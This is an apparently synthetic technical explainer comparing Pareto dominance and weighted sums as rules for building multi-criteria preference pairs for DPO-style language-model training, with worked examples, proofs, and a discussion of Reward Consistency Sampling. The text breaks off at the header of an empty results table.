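# Pareto dominance and weighted sums as rules for building preference pairs

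## Preference pairs when responses are scored on several criteria

Preference training is a late stage of building a language model. Developers collect two responses to each of many prompts, label one "chosen" and the other "rejected", and train the model to favour the chosen one. The two labelled responses form a preference pair. In early systems, people chose the labels by reading both responses. Many developers now derive the labels from scores given by a reward model (a network trained to rate responses), another language model acting as a judge, or an automatic check such as a unit test for code.

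When each response has a single score, the one with the higher score is preferred. Most developers want more than one quality, though, and these can conflict. The most helpful answer to a question about medication, for example, may also be the riskiest one to give. Developers then need a rule for choosing the better of two responses. Under Pareto dominance, a notion from economics and multi-objective optimisation, a response is preferred only if it is at least as good as the other on every criterion and strictly better on at least one. Under a weighted sum, each score is multiplied by a fixed weight, and the response with the higher total is preferred. Dominance leaves many pairs unlabelled, while a weighted sum labels nearly all of them, including pairs in which the preferred response is plainly worse on something the developers care about.

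### From prompt to pair

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic procedure, which is to sample two responses to each prompt from the model, ask people which they prefer, and train on the answers. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the now-conventional version, which doesn't use human labellers. The model produces several responses to a prompt, often five, and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.

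Developers often score responses on several criteria but combine the scores into one number before forming pairs. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe for training a chat model, is an example. Four models from a pool each answer the prompt, and GPT-4o rates every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The developers average the four ratings, take the answer with the highest mean as chosen, and pick the rejected answer at random from those with a lower mean. An average is a weighted sum with equal weights, so a point of honesty counts exactly as much as a point of helpfulness. *UltraFeedback* (2023), the dataset on which the Tulu 3 developers modelled their pipeline, also reports a reward model trained on averages of this kind.

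### What training does with a pair

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is one of the most widely used ways to train on preference pairs. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward model to the pairs and then runs reinforcement learning against it. DPO trains the language model on the pairs directly. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, it minimises

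$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally a copy from before training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. The logarithm $h(y)$ measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. The loss falls when $h(y)$ grows more for the chosen response than for the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues show from the gradient that each update raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected response's, with more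 weight on pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

The formula does not include the scores. At the start of training, the model equals its frozen copy, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has the same weight, whether its scores differ by a tenth of a point or by five points, and whether its label is right or wrong. The criteria therefore affect training only through which pairs are chosen and which response in each pair is labeled as preferred.

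The loss also depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, so both probabilities can fall as long as the rejected response's falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained three models of one to eight billion parameters on a single prompt with one-word answers, and the preferred word's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 in every run. In a more realistic test, they used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. They trace the effect to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations in the model, and removing the most similar pairs largely prevented it. Neither dominance nor a weighted sum takes this similarity into account, so a correctly labelled pair can still cause displacement.

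Displacement also seems hard to reverse. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, tracked individual chosen responses through four passes over a summarisation dataset. Of the responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three. This figure comes from one model and one dataset. With a modified loss on the same data, it was 4.21%.

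Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does not need preference pairs. The model samples a group of responses to one prompt, and training raises or lowers each response's probability according to its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, a response's value therefore depends entirely on how it compares with the other responses in its group. With several criteria, the simplest extension is to use a weighted sum of the scores as the reward.

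### Definitions

Suppose that $M$ criteria score every response to a prompt, and that higher is better on each. The reward vector of response $a$ is the list of its scores, $\mathbf{r}_a = (r_a^1, \dots, r_a^M)$. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPDPO*, give Pareto dominance in its standard form:

$$a \succ_P b \iff r_a^i \ge r_b^i \ \text{for every } i, \ \text{ and } \ r_a^i > r_b^i \ \text{for at least one } i$$

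A stricter relation, all-criteria dominance, requires $r_a^i > r_b^i$ for every $i$. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, impose it on the new responses they generate for training. The two relations differ in how they treat ties. A response with scores (4, 5) Pareto-dominates one with scores (3, 5) but does not beat it on every criterion. Ties are frequent enough for this to matter on a five-point scale, and even more so with pass-or-fail checks.

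Two responses are incomparable, or conflicting, when each scores higher than the other on at least one criterion, so that $r_a^i > r_b^i$ for some criterion $i$ and $r_a^j < r_b^j$ for another criterion $j$. Neither response dominates the other, even if one advantage is much larger than the other. Two responses with identical reward vectors also have no dominance relation, but they do not conflict.

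The weighted sum of a response is

$$s_w(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\, r_a^i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i = 1$$

and $a$ counts as better than $b$ when $s_w(a) > s_w(b)$. Only an exact tie leaves a pair unordered. The literature calls this linear scalarisation; Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, use it to train a whole family of models, one for each setting of the weights. The weights fix an exchange rate between criteria. With 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, one extra point of helpfulness makes up for four lost points of harmlessness. Dominance has no exchange rate at all.

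### Five candidates

Take five responses to one prompt, with scores from 0 to 10 for helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum, 0.5 and 0.5 | Weighted sum, 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| E | 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Five responses make ten pairs. Dominance orders four of them: B over D, B over E, C over E and D over E. In all four, the better response is ahead on both criteria, so all-criteria dominance gives the same list. The criteria conflict on the other six pairs, four of which involve A. A is the most helpful response and the least harmless, so it neither dominates nor is dominated by any other response. The non-dominated responses are A, B and C.

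With equal weights, the weighted sum orders nine of the ten pairs and leaves A and C tied at 5.5. The nine include the four dominance pairs, with the same winners, and five pairs on which the criteria conflict. B scores highest overall and E lowest, so a developer who pairs the best response with the worst would prefer B to E. The dominance rule also gives this pair, because B beats E on both criteria.

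Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 order all ten pairs. A now scores highest, at 7.6, and E still scores lowest, at 1.4. But A does not dominate E, because E scores 3 for harmlessness and A scores 2. The best-against-worst pair therefore teaches the model to prefer the more harmful response. Giving up one point of harmlessness for eight of helpfulness may be sensible, but the developer made that trade-off by choosing the weights. The new weights also put A over B and D over C, reversing their order under equal weights.

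### Ordering, extraction and loss

A method that builds preference pairs and trains on them needs an ordering, which determines for any two responses whether one is better; an extraction rule, which determines which of the ordered pairs go into the training set; and a loss to train on those pairs. The terms "dominance" and "weighted sum" refer only to the ordering.

The choice of which pairs to keep can affect the amount of conflict in the training set as much as the ordering does. When equal weights order the five candidates, keeping every ordered pair gives nine pairs, five of them conflicting. Keeping only the pair with the widest gap gives B over E, which has no conflict. The Tulu 3 recipe pairs B with a random response from the other four, and half the time the rejected response is A or C, each of which beats B on one criterion. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the same recipe always puts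 A on the chosen side, and every pair it can produce is conflicting. Dominance leaves no single best response among A, B and C, so "best against worst" is undefined until someone adds a way to choose between them. An experiment that compares all dominance pairs with the best-against-worst pair of a weighted sum changes the amount of data as well as the ordering, because dominance gives four pairs for this prompt and the weighted sum gives one.

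Xiao and colleagues measured the effect of extraction alone, keeping the ordering and loss fixed. They sampled 200 responses per prompt, scored them with one reward model, and marked seven points along the scores: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. Pairing each point with every lower one gave 21 training sets, and they ran DPO on each set with four models. The best results usually came from a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected response two below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that combination reached a win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark in which a language model compares answers, with a correction for length. Pairing the maximum with the minimum, the widest gap, did about three points worse. They suspect overfitting, because those pairs also produced the lowest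 training loss. Pairing two good responses, at two and one standard deviations above the mean, gave only 34.63%. One benchmark is weak evidence for the exact optimum, but a spread of more than 13 points is good evidence that extraction matters even when the ordering is fixed.

Published preference datasets already have a rule for selecting pairs built in. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes the rule in the common two-response version of UltraFeedback: the response with the highest overall score is chosen, and one of the other three is rejected at random. In some of these pairs, both responses have the same score. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of open preference datasets, points out that the label is then arbitrary. DPO still trains on these pairs as it does on any others.

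*MAPES* (2026) instead sorts UltraFeedback's pairs by criterion. It starts with 43,080 pairs whose overall preference already favours the chosen response, and assigns each to the value (helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or instruction-following) on which that response has the largest lead. The chosen response needs to lead on only one value, and 37,663 pairs qualify. After setting aside 2,000 pairs for validation, it cuts every group to the size of the smallest, which leaves 21,828 pairs for training. This last step accounts for most of the lost pairs, which are removed to balance the values and not because their labels are in doubt.

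The choice of loss also affects results. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) varies pair selection and the loss separately, comparing DPO, IPO and SimPO. With UltraFeedback's original pairs, the average gain over the starting model on four benchmarks ranged from 0.036 to 0.181 depending on the loss, though a single benchmark accounts for most of that spread. Dominance pairs can also be used outside DPO, as in Xu and colleagues' work, which uses them in an auxiliary term alongside a GRPO-style objective.

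Weights can also be applied in the loss, without changing the labels. Zhou and colleagues train on pairs labelled by a single criterion and correct for the other criteria with a margin inside the DPO formula. If A is labelled as preferred to C on helpfulness, with equal weights and the scores above as rewards, C's seven-point lead in harmlessness becomes a margin that nearly cancels the pair's initial push towards A. This is consistent with the tie between the two weighted sums. Plain DPO, given the same pair and label, would push towards A at the standard starting strength.

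## How dominance and weighted sums differ mathematically

Changing the weights reversed two of the pairs among the five candidates, but none of the four dominance pairs. No weights could have reversed those four. This follows from a short equivalence, which also leads to most of the differences between the two rules.

### Dominance as agreement among all weights

Response $a$ is at least as good as response $b$ on every criterion exactly when no set of non-negative weights gives $a$ the lower sum:

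$$r_a^i \ge r_b^i \ \text{for every } i \iff s_w(a) \ge s_w(b) \ \text{for every } w \text{ with } w_i \ge 0,\ \sum_{i} w_i = 1$$

To prove it, write the difference between the sums as

$$s_w(a) - s_w(b) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,(r_a^i - r_b^i)$$

If $a$ is at least as good as $b$ on every criterion, then under any nonnegative weights, no term in the weighted sum of their differences is negative, so the total isn't either. Conversely, suppose $a$'s weighted sum is at least as high as $b$'s under all such weights. Putting all the weight on criterion $i$ reduces the difference to $r_a^i - r_b^i$, which must then be zero or more. This holds for each criterion, so $a$ is at least as good as $b$ on all of them.

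Pareto dominance means that $a$'s weighted sum is never lower than the other response's, and is higher whenever all weights are positive. If a weight is zero, the sums can tie, as they do for responses scoring (4, 5) and (3, 5) when the second criterion carries all the weight. All-criteria dominance means that $a$ has the higher sum under every set of weights, including those with zeros. For trained models, *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) points out that a policy (a model seen as a rule for producing responses) that maximises a sum with all weights positive is Pareto optimal. If some weight is zero, it may still be possible to improve the policy on the ignored criterion without making it worse on any other.

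A weighted sum therefore gives every dominance pair and adds pairs whose direction depends on the weights. With only two criteria, if $a$ leads by $g$ points on helpfulness and trails by $l$ points on harmlessness, $a$ wins when the weight on helpfulness is above $l/(g+l)$. A leads B by three points on helpfulness and trails by four on harmlessness, so A wins when the weight on helpfulness is above 4/7.

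| Conflicting pair | First response wins when the helpfulness weight is above |
|---|---|
| A against E | 1/9 (0.11) |
| A against D; B against C | 3/7 (0.43) |
| A against C | 1/2 |
| A against B; D against C | 4/7 (0.57) |

A developer who is unsure of the weights can use these turning points to keep only the pairs that every weight in a chosen range orders the same way. The range from 0.45 to 0.55 keeps nine of the ten pairs, all but A against C. The range from 0.3 to 0.7 keeps five, which are the four dominance pairs and A over E. The full range from 0 to 1 keeps only the dominance pairs.

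Weights can also combine losses instead of scores, with different results. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each criterion its own labels and DPO loss. On a conflicting pair, the two losses have opposite labels, so at the start of training their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. With equal weights, the gradients cancel. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, they leave a push towards the more helpful response at 60% of the usual strength. The loss doesn't include the scores, so the push is the same for A against E, where A is one point less harmless, as for A against C, where A is seven points less harmless. On a pair that satisfies all-criteria dominance, every loss has the same label, so the gradients don't cancel.

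### Changing the scale of a criterion

Suppose the harmlessness scorer used a scale from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, so that every harmlessness score is ten times larger. With equal weights, the sums become 14.5 for A, 33 for B, 46 for C, 27.5 for D and 15.5 for E. C replaces B as the top response, and A replaces E as the bottom one. Keeping the old scores and giving helpfulness a weight of 1/11 would produce the same ranking, because that weight is low enough for E to overtake A. All four dominance relations still hold, and no new ones appear.

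The same holds for any strictly increasing rescaling, and each criterion can have a different one. If $g$ is strictly increasing, then $g(r_a^i) \ge g(r_b^i)$ exactly when $r_a^i \ge r_b^i$, and dominance depends only on these comparisons. *On the probability of a Pareto record* (Fill and Sun, 2024) uses this fact to study non-dominated points without fixing a scale. Rescaling can, however, change a ranking by weighted sum. Squaring the original scores preserves the order on each criterion, but with equal weights it gives A and C 42.5 each and B 36, so B drops from first place to third.

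Developers often standardise each criterion before adding, by dividing its scores by their standard deviation. This removes the arbitrary unit, but it makes the exchange rate between the criteria depend on which responses the model produced. Among the five candidates, the standard deviation is 2.87 for helpfulness and 2.45 for harmlessness, so an equal-weight sum of standardised scores puts C above A. Without E, the worst response, both standard deviations are 2.5 and A and C tie, so training would favour C over A only because E is in the set.

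In *Preference-Based Optimisation for Integrated Design and Group Decision-Making*, a paper on engineering design, Wolfert (2026) argues more generally that normalising and adding scores assumes measurement properties that preference data don't have. This objection also applies to reward models, because scores from two networks trained on different data have no common unit, so "equal weights" has no fixed meaning.

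Dominance is not invariant to rescalings that merge different scores. If the five candidates' scores are converted to passes and fails, with a pass at 5 or more, B and D pass on both criteria, A passes only on helpfulness, C only on harmlessness, and E on neither. B and D now have identical scores, so they no longer form a preference pair. But A now dominates E, because both fail on harmlessness, where they had differed by one point. By hiding such conflicts, coarser scores can increase the number of pairs that dominance orders, in this case from four of the ten to eight.

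### How many pairs dominance keeps

Take two responses whose scores on the $M$ criteria are independent of one another and continuous, so that ties don't occur. The first response wins on any given criterion with probability 1/2 and on all of them with probability $2^{-M}$. The second is just as likely to win on all of them, so

$$P(\text{one dominates the other}) = 2 \cdot 2^{-M} = 2^{1-M}$$

Each additional criterion halves the average number of pairs that dominance keeps. Eight responses make 28 pairs, of which dominance keeps an average of 14 with two criteria, 7 with three and 1.75 with five. A weighted sum keeps all 28 regardless of the number of criteria. The shape of the score distributions makes no difference, since replacing each score with its quantile turns any such case into one with uniform scores, as Ilienko and Jin (2026) note in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*.

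The number of non-dominated responses also has an exact formula. Sort $n$ responses from best to worst on one criterion. Only the responses ahead of the $j$th can dominate it, so it is non-dominated if it is non-dominated among the first $j$ on the remaining criteria. Writing $N_M(n)$ for the expected number of non-dominated responses, this gives

$$N_M(n) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{N_{M-1}(j)}{j}, \qquad N_1(n) = 1$$

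With two criteria, the sum is $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/8$, or 2.72. Substituting the two-criteria values back in gives 4.46 for three criteria.

| Criteria | Expected dominance pairs, out of 28 | Expected non-dominated responses, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.46 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 5.82 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 6.74 |

These values agree with the closed form that Fill and Sun derive,

$$N_M(n) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} (-1)^{j-1}\binom{n}{j}\, j^{-(M-1)}$$

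The better-known large-sample approximation, $(\log n)^{M-1}/(M-1)!$, is inaccurate for eight responses. It gives 2.08 with two criteria and 2.16 with three, and the second figure is less than half the true value.

Sampling more responses produces more dominance pairs, but the number of criteria a developer can use grows slowly. Ilienko and Jin find that, for large $n$, dominated points almost disappear when the number of criteria is close to $2\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of responses. Doubling the number of responses therefore allows only two more criteria. For eight responses, the formula gives six criteria, and the exact expected number of dominance pairs is then 0.875 per prompt. A developer with eight responses and six independent criteria would get no pair from many prompts.

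Real criteria are rarely independent, and correlation changes both the number of pairs dominance orders and the number of non-dominated responses. If two criteria always rank responses in the same order, dominance orders every pair and leaves one non-dominated response. If the two scores always add up to the same total, a gain on one means an equal loss on the other, and dominance orders no pairs. Fill and Sun prove that every average between these extremes is possible with two or more criteria. For two criteria with jointly normal scores and correlation $\rho$, dominance orders an expected fraction $1/2 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$ of pairs. A correlation of 0.5 gives about 19 of the 28 pairs, and −0.5 gives about 9.

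Negative dependence also makes the front grow faster with the number of responses. *Multivariate records based on dominance* (2010) analyses points spread evenly over a region where the scores' sum cannot exceed a fixed limit, and finds that the front grows in proportion to $n^{1-1/M}$, whereas independent scores give only a power of $\log n$. With two criteria and a hundred responses, that means about 17 non-dominated responses instead of 5. The independent case is a baseline for measured conflict rates, and helpfulness and harmlessness could easily fall below it.

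### Responses that no weights select

The most common mathematical objection to weighted sums is that they miss some good compromises. Without B, candidate D, with scores (5, 5), becomes non-dominated, since A is less harmless and C is less helpful. With weight $w$ on helpfulness, D's sum is always 5, A's is $2 + 7w$ and C's is $9 - 7w$. A's and C's sums add up to 11, so the larger is at least 5.5 and D never ranks first. On a plot of the two scores, D lies below the straight line from A to C, so the front has a dent there, which is what "non-convex" means in the objection. Optimisation researchers call a candidate "supported" if some weights can select it, so D is unsupported.

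Whether a response is supported depends on the scale of the scores. B is supported with the original scores but not after squaring, because its weighted sum is then 36 whatever the weights, while either A or C reaches at least 42.5.

Other ways of combining scores, such as the weighted Tchebycheff rule, can select D. This rule measures how far each response falls short of an ideal point on each objective and picks the response whose worst shortfall is smallest. With (9, 9) as the ideal and equal weights, the worst shortfall is 7 for A and C and 4 for D, so the rule picks D. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which searches for better versions of the software around an AI agent, uses the rule for this reason. Its results suggest the advantage isn't always needed. In one search, only two candidates were non-dominated in the early generations, and by the last generation a single candidate was best on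 both objectives.

For preference pairs, the objection applies mainly to extraction rules that take the response with the highest sum as chosen. Without B, such a rule can never put D on the chosen side, because no weights rank D above both A and C. A rule that keeps every ordered pair still ranks D above E under all weights, above A when the helpfulness weight is below 3/7, and above C when that weight exceeds 4/7.

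### From candidates to stochastic policies

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, apply the same objection to training. They argue that fixed weights cannot reach the non-convex parts of the Pareto front of trained policies, and propose changing the weights during training. The argument is correct when the policy front is non-convex, but that front can be convex even when the front of a set of candidate responses is not.

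A language model is a stochastic policy that gives each response a probability, and training usually maximises expected reward. A policy that answers with A half the time and C half the time has expected scores of (5.5, 5.5), which dominate D's (5, 5). If the policy can use any probabilities, its achievable expected scores fill the region spanned by the candidates, including the line from A to C. That region is convex, so it no longer has the dent. Averaging over many prompts keeps it convex. By the supporting hyperplane theorem, every Pareto-optimal point of a convex set maximises the weighted sum for some choice of non-negative weights.

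Similar results hold for decisions made over many steps. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the achievable values as a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the values of deterministic policies. With $K$ objectives, mixing at most $K$ of these policies can reach an optimum, even when the user's overall preference is not a weighted sum. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may be stochastic, but can miss some if policies must be deterministic.

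Even when a weighted sum can find a policy, the weights may give little control over which policy training finds. Without B, any helpfulness weight above 1/2 makes "always A" the best policy, any weight below 1/2 makes "always C" the best, and at exactly 1/2 every mixture of the two ties. Qiu and colleagues count this as a reason to prefer Tchebycheff rules even for stochastic policies.

Preference training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which removes the ties. In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) show that the penalised problem is strictly convex in how often the policy takes each action. Under their assumptions, each set of weights has one best policy, and every Pareto-optimal point can be reached with some set of weights. Evenly spaced weights still cover the front unevenly. Suppose the reference model gives A and C equal probability and the penalty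 strength $\beta$ is 1. Raising the helpfulness weight from 0.5 to 0.6 moves A's probability from 50% to 80%, while raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 adds less than half a percentage point.

The objection to fixed weights in training depends on what a real network can represent. The non-convex relation between a model's parameters and its rewards, which Lu and colleagues point to, isn't enough to establish the objection, because Jiang and colleagues also start from a non-convex problem and still obtain a front that weights can cover. A network with too little capacity to produce the right mixture on every prompt could have a non-convex front, and training could also get stuck before reaching the front. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. On a set of maths problems, Lu and colleagues compared one of their methods with fixed weights in nine settings, using three training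 algorithms and three sets of starting weights. Their method improved average accuracy, brevity and clarity together in four of the nine. They also report that some objectives are easier to learn and level off early, which would make it useful to change the weights during training even on a convex front.

The coin-toss policy is balanced only on average. Each user receives either the least harmless response or an unhelpful one, never one that scores 5 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer who wants every response to be acceptable therefore has a further reason to keep D as a target, and this requirement can't be written as expected reward.

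### Trade-offs that dominance leaves open

Dominance does not rank two options when each is better on a different criterion, and its critics regard this as its main failing. Wolfert argues that Pareto optimality is not a decision criterion, because it leaves a set of options when people need to choose one, and the set grows with the number of objectives.

Özer and Wolfert (2026), in *Ordering Is Not Deciding*, add that filtering by dominance can discard the best option before anyone states a preference. In their simplest case, two measures vary freely within fixed ranges, so the options fill a rectangle. Whichever direction counts as better on each measure, only one corner is non-dominated. If the person deciding wants a middle value, the filter discards it. Özer and Wolfert built six such problems to test whether a guarantee exists, so the results don't show how often the failure happens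 in practice. Response length would be a natural example for language models. If longer counts as better, dominance will keep favouring longer responses even when they exceed the length readers want. Scoring closeness to a target length fixes this for one reader, but two groups of readers with different targets need two criteria, and these will conflict. A weighted sum of the raw measures also fails when the preferred value is in the middle.

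The reply to the first complaint is that building a training set doesn't require a complete ordering. An engineer has to pick one bridge design, but DPO accepts any collection of pairs, so a prompt that yields four is as usable as one that yields ten. Leaving out the pair of A and B means less data but doesn't stop training, and the developer avoids labelling a trade-off that nobody has thought about.

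This reply only partly works, because the trained model will still make trade-offs. Among the five candidates, dominance puts B on the chosen side twice, and C and D once each. A appears in no pair, so its probability can change only indirectly, through parameters shared with other responses or because probabilities must add up to one. Training therefore encourages B, the balanced response, the most and does not directly encourage A, the most helpful one, although dominance ranks neither above the other. The selection of pairs still affects which responses the model favors, even though the developer chose no weights.

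### When a fitted reward reverses agreed pairs

A sum of the scores with non-negative weights cannot reverse a dominance pair, by the equivalence at the start of this section. A new reward function fitted to the agreed pairs may reverse some of them. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) discusses rewards that are linear in a response's features, the numbers a model uses to represent it. The agreement there is among people's rankings instead of criteria, but the structure is the same. In the paper's example, three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, have a single feature equal to 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward with a non-zero slope either rises or falls along this line, so it can produce only two of the six possible rankings. If everyone ranks $b$ first, both of those rankings reverse at least one unanimous preference.

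More features help, but they don't remove the problem. Nasipuri and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Ge and colleagues that fitting a linear reward with a standard convex loss, including the Bradley–Terry loss behind most reward models, can reverse unanimous preferences even when some linear reward would agree with all of them. The loss is summed over all pairs, so minimizing it can mean getting a unanimous pair wrong to fit other pairs better. Hollender and Kraiczy later showed that the same failure can occur with polynomial rewards of limited degree.

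Nasipuri and colleagues propose a fitting method that penalizes the linear reward for each agreed comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, it produced 16.12% fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. A developer who selects pairs by dominance and then fits one reward model to them would need to check that model against the original pairs, since selecting pairs this way doesn't guarantee that the model will rank them the same way.

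## Keeping only pairs on which every reward agrees: Reward Consistency Sampling

A developer can train directly on agreed pairs without fitting a separate reward model to them. In *Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this on a safety-trained model to see whether it could become more helpful without becoming less safe. They call a pair reward-consistent if it satisfies all-criteria dominance, so a tie on any criterion rules it out. The work later appeared in Findings of ACL 2026 as *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, but the numbers below are from the April 2025 version.

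The problem comes from training on one criterion at a time. Developers often train first on a harmlessness dataset and then on a helpfulness dataset whose labels ignore harmlessness. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset widely used for helpfulness, Xu and colleagues found that the chosen response is no more harmless than the rejected one in 40% of pairs. The figure would be 50% if the two criteria were independent, so they agree only a little more often than chance. Under the joint normal model of the previous section, 40% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31.

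### MODPO: the other rewards as a margin

Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO), the method of Zhou and colleagues, keeps the conflicting pairs but trains on them less strongly. It starts from a weighted sum of rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. If $h(y)$ is again the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become, the policy that maximises this objective satisfies

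$$\sum_{i} w_i\, r_i(y) = \beta\, h(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Suppose that the labels come from criterion $k$. Solving for $r_k$ and subtracting the rejected response's value from the chosen one's removes $Z(x)$:

$$r_k(y_w) - r_k(y_l) = \frac{\beta}{w_k}\big[h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big] - \frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{i \neq k} w_i\big[r_i(y_w) - r_i(y_l)\big]$$

The MODPO loss is $-\log \sigma$ of the right-hand side, averaged over the pairs. The last term is the margin, which requires reward models only for the other criteria. Developers can train those models once and reuse them for every setting of the weights.

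In theory, MODPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods on 10,000 pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They found that MODPO's trade-offs were at least as good, and that training one model took 4.0 GPU hours instead of 13.8. They list the weighted sum as a limitation because people's preferences may not combine linearly.

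With two criteria, each pair's weight in the first update is proportional to $\sigma\big((w_2/w_1)\,\delta\big)$, where $\delta$ is the chosen response's lead on the second criterion. Without a margin, this value would be 0.5 for every pair. If the same five candidates are labeled for helpfulness, equal weights give 0.95 for B over E, where B is also three points more harmless, and 0.001 for A over C, where A is seven points less harmless. Xu and colleagues used weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in their experiments, which give 0.58 for B over E and 0.31 for A over C, so the most conflicting pair still has 63% of the weight it would have without a margin.

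### What the gradient lemma proves

For losses of this kind, let $G_1$ be a pair's gradient for the current objective, $G_{1+2}$ its gradient after adding the second objective's margin, and $\Delta G_2 = G_{1+2} - G_1$. Xu and colleagues prove that $G_1 \cdot \Delta G_2 \ge 0$ exactly when the pair is reward-consistent.

To see why, write $u$ for the current value of $(\beta/w_1)[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]$ and $v$ for the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. Then

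$$G_1 = -\frac{\beta}{w_1}\,\sigma(-u)\,v, \qquad G_{1+2} = -\frac{\beta}{w_1}\,\sigma\Big(-u + \frac{w_2}{w_1}\,\delta\Big)\,v$$

and so

$$G_1 \cdot \Delta G_2 = \Big(\frac{\beta}{w_1}\Big)^2 \sigma(-u)\Big[\sigma\Big(-u + \frac{w_2}{w_1}\,\delta\Big) - \sigma(-u)\Big]\,\lVert v \rVert^2$$

Because $\sigma$ is increasing, the bracket has the same sign as $\delta$. The label guarantees that the chosen response is better on the first criterion, so a positive $\delta$ means the pair is consistent.

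The lemma needs two small corrections. If the responses tie on the second criterion, the product is zero and satisfies the inequality, but the strict definition does not count the pair as consistent. The proof also covers only two objectives, which Xu and colleagues say loses no generality. With three objectives, the margin depends on a weighted sum of the other two leads. If the chosen response is five points ahead on the second criterion and one point behind on the third, with equal weights, the combined margin strengthens the push even though the pair is inconsistent. The lemma still holds if each objective's contribution is considered separately.

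Both gradients lie along the same line, so "opposing" is meant weakly here. On an inconsistent pair, the margin reduces the push towards the chosen response but never reverses it. MODPO can still reach the weighted-sum optimum in theory because it assumes random labels, so the less likely label sometimes appears. A dataset with one fixed label per pair doesn't provide this balance. Filtering is the extreme version of the margin, because as $w_2/w_1$ grows, the starting weight approaches 1 for every consistent pair and 0 for every pair with a negative $\delta$.

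The lemma doesn't show that training on consistent pairs keeps a model harmless, so the evidence for filtering has to come from the experiments. The lemma concerns the gradient on one pair, while the safety test uses different prompts, and training changes the model's responses to those through shared parameters. Even on the same prompt, likelihood displacement could move probability from the chosen response to a third one more harmful than either. Most of the experiments also use plain DPO, which has no margin and therefore no $\Delta G_2$.

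### Training on the consistent half of a dataset

The first experiment starts from Llama-3-SFT, a version of Llama 3 trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Xu and colleagues trained it for safety by running DPO on 10,000 harmlessness pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. They then used the safety-trained model to score the harmlessness of every response in a helpfulness dataset. A model trained with DPO can do this because it defines an implicit reward, which here is higher for responses that safety training made more likely. They split the helpfulness dataset into consistent and inconsistent pairs and continued training the safety-trained model on each part and on the whole.

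The harmless rate is the share of harmful requests from the safety benchmark AdvBench for which the classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B labels the model's response harmless. The helpful win rate is the share of AlpacaEval instructions for which GPT-4o chooses the model's answer over that of Llama-3-SFT.

| Helpfulness pairs used for training | Harmless rate (%) | Change | Helpful win rate (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
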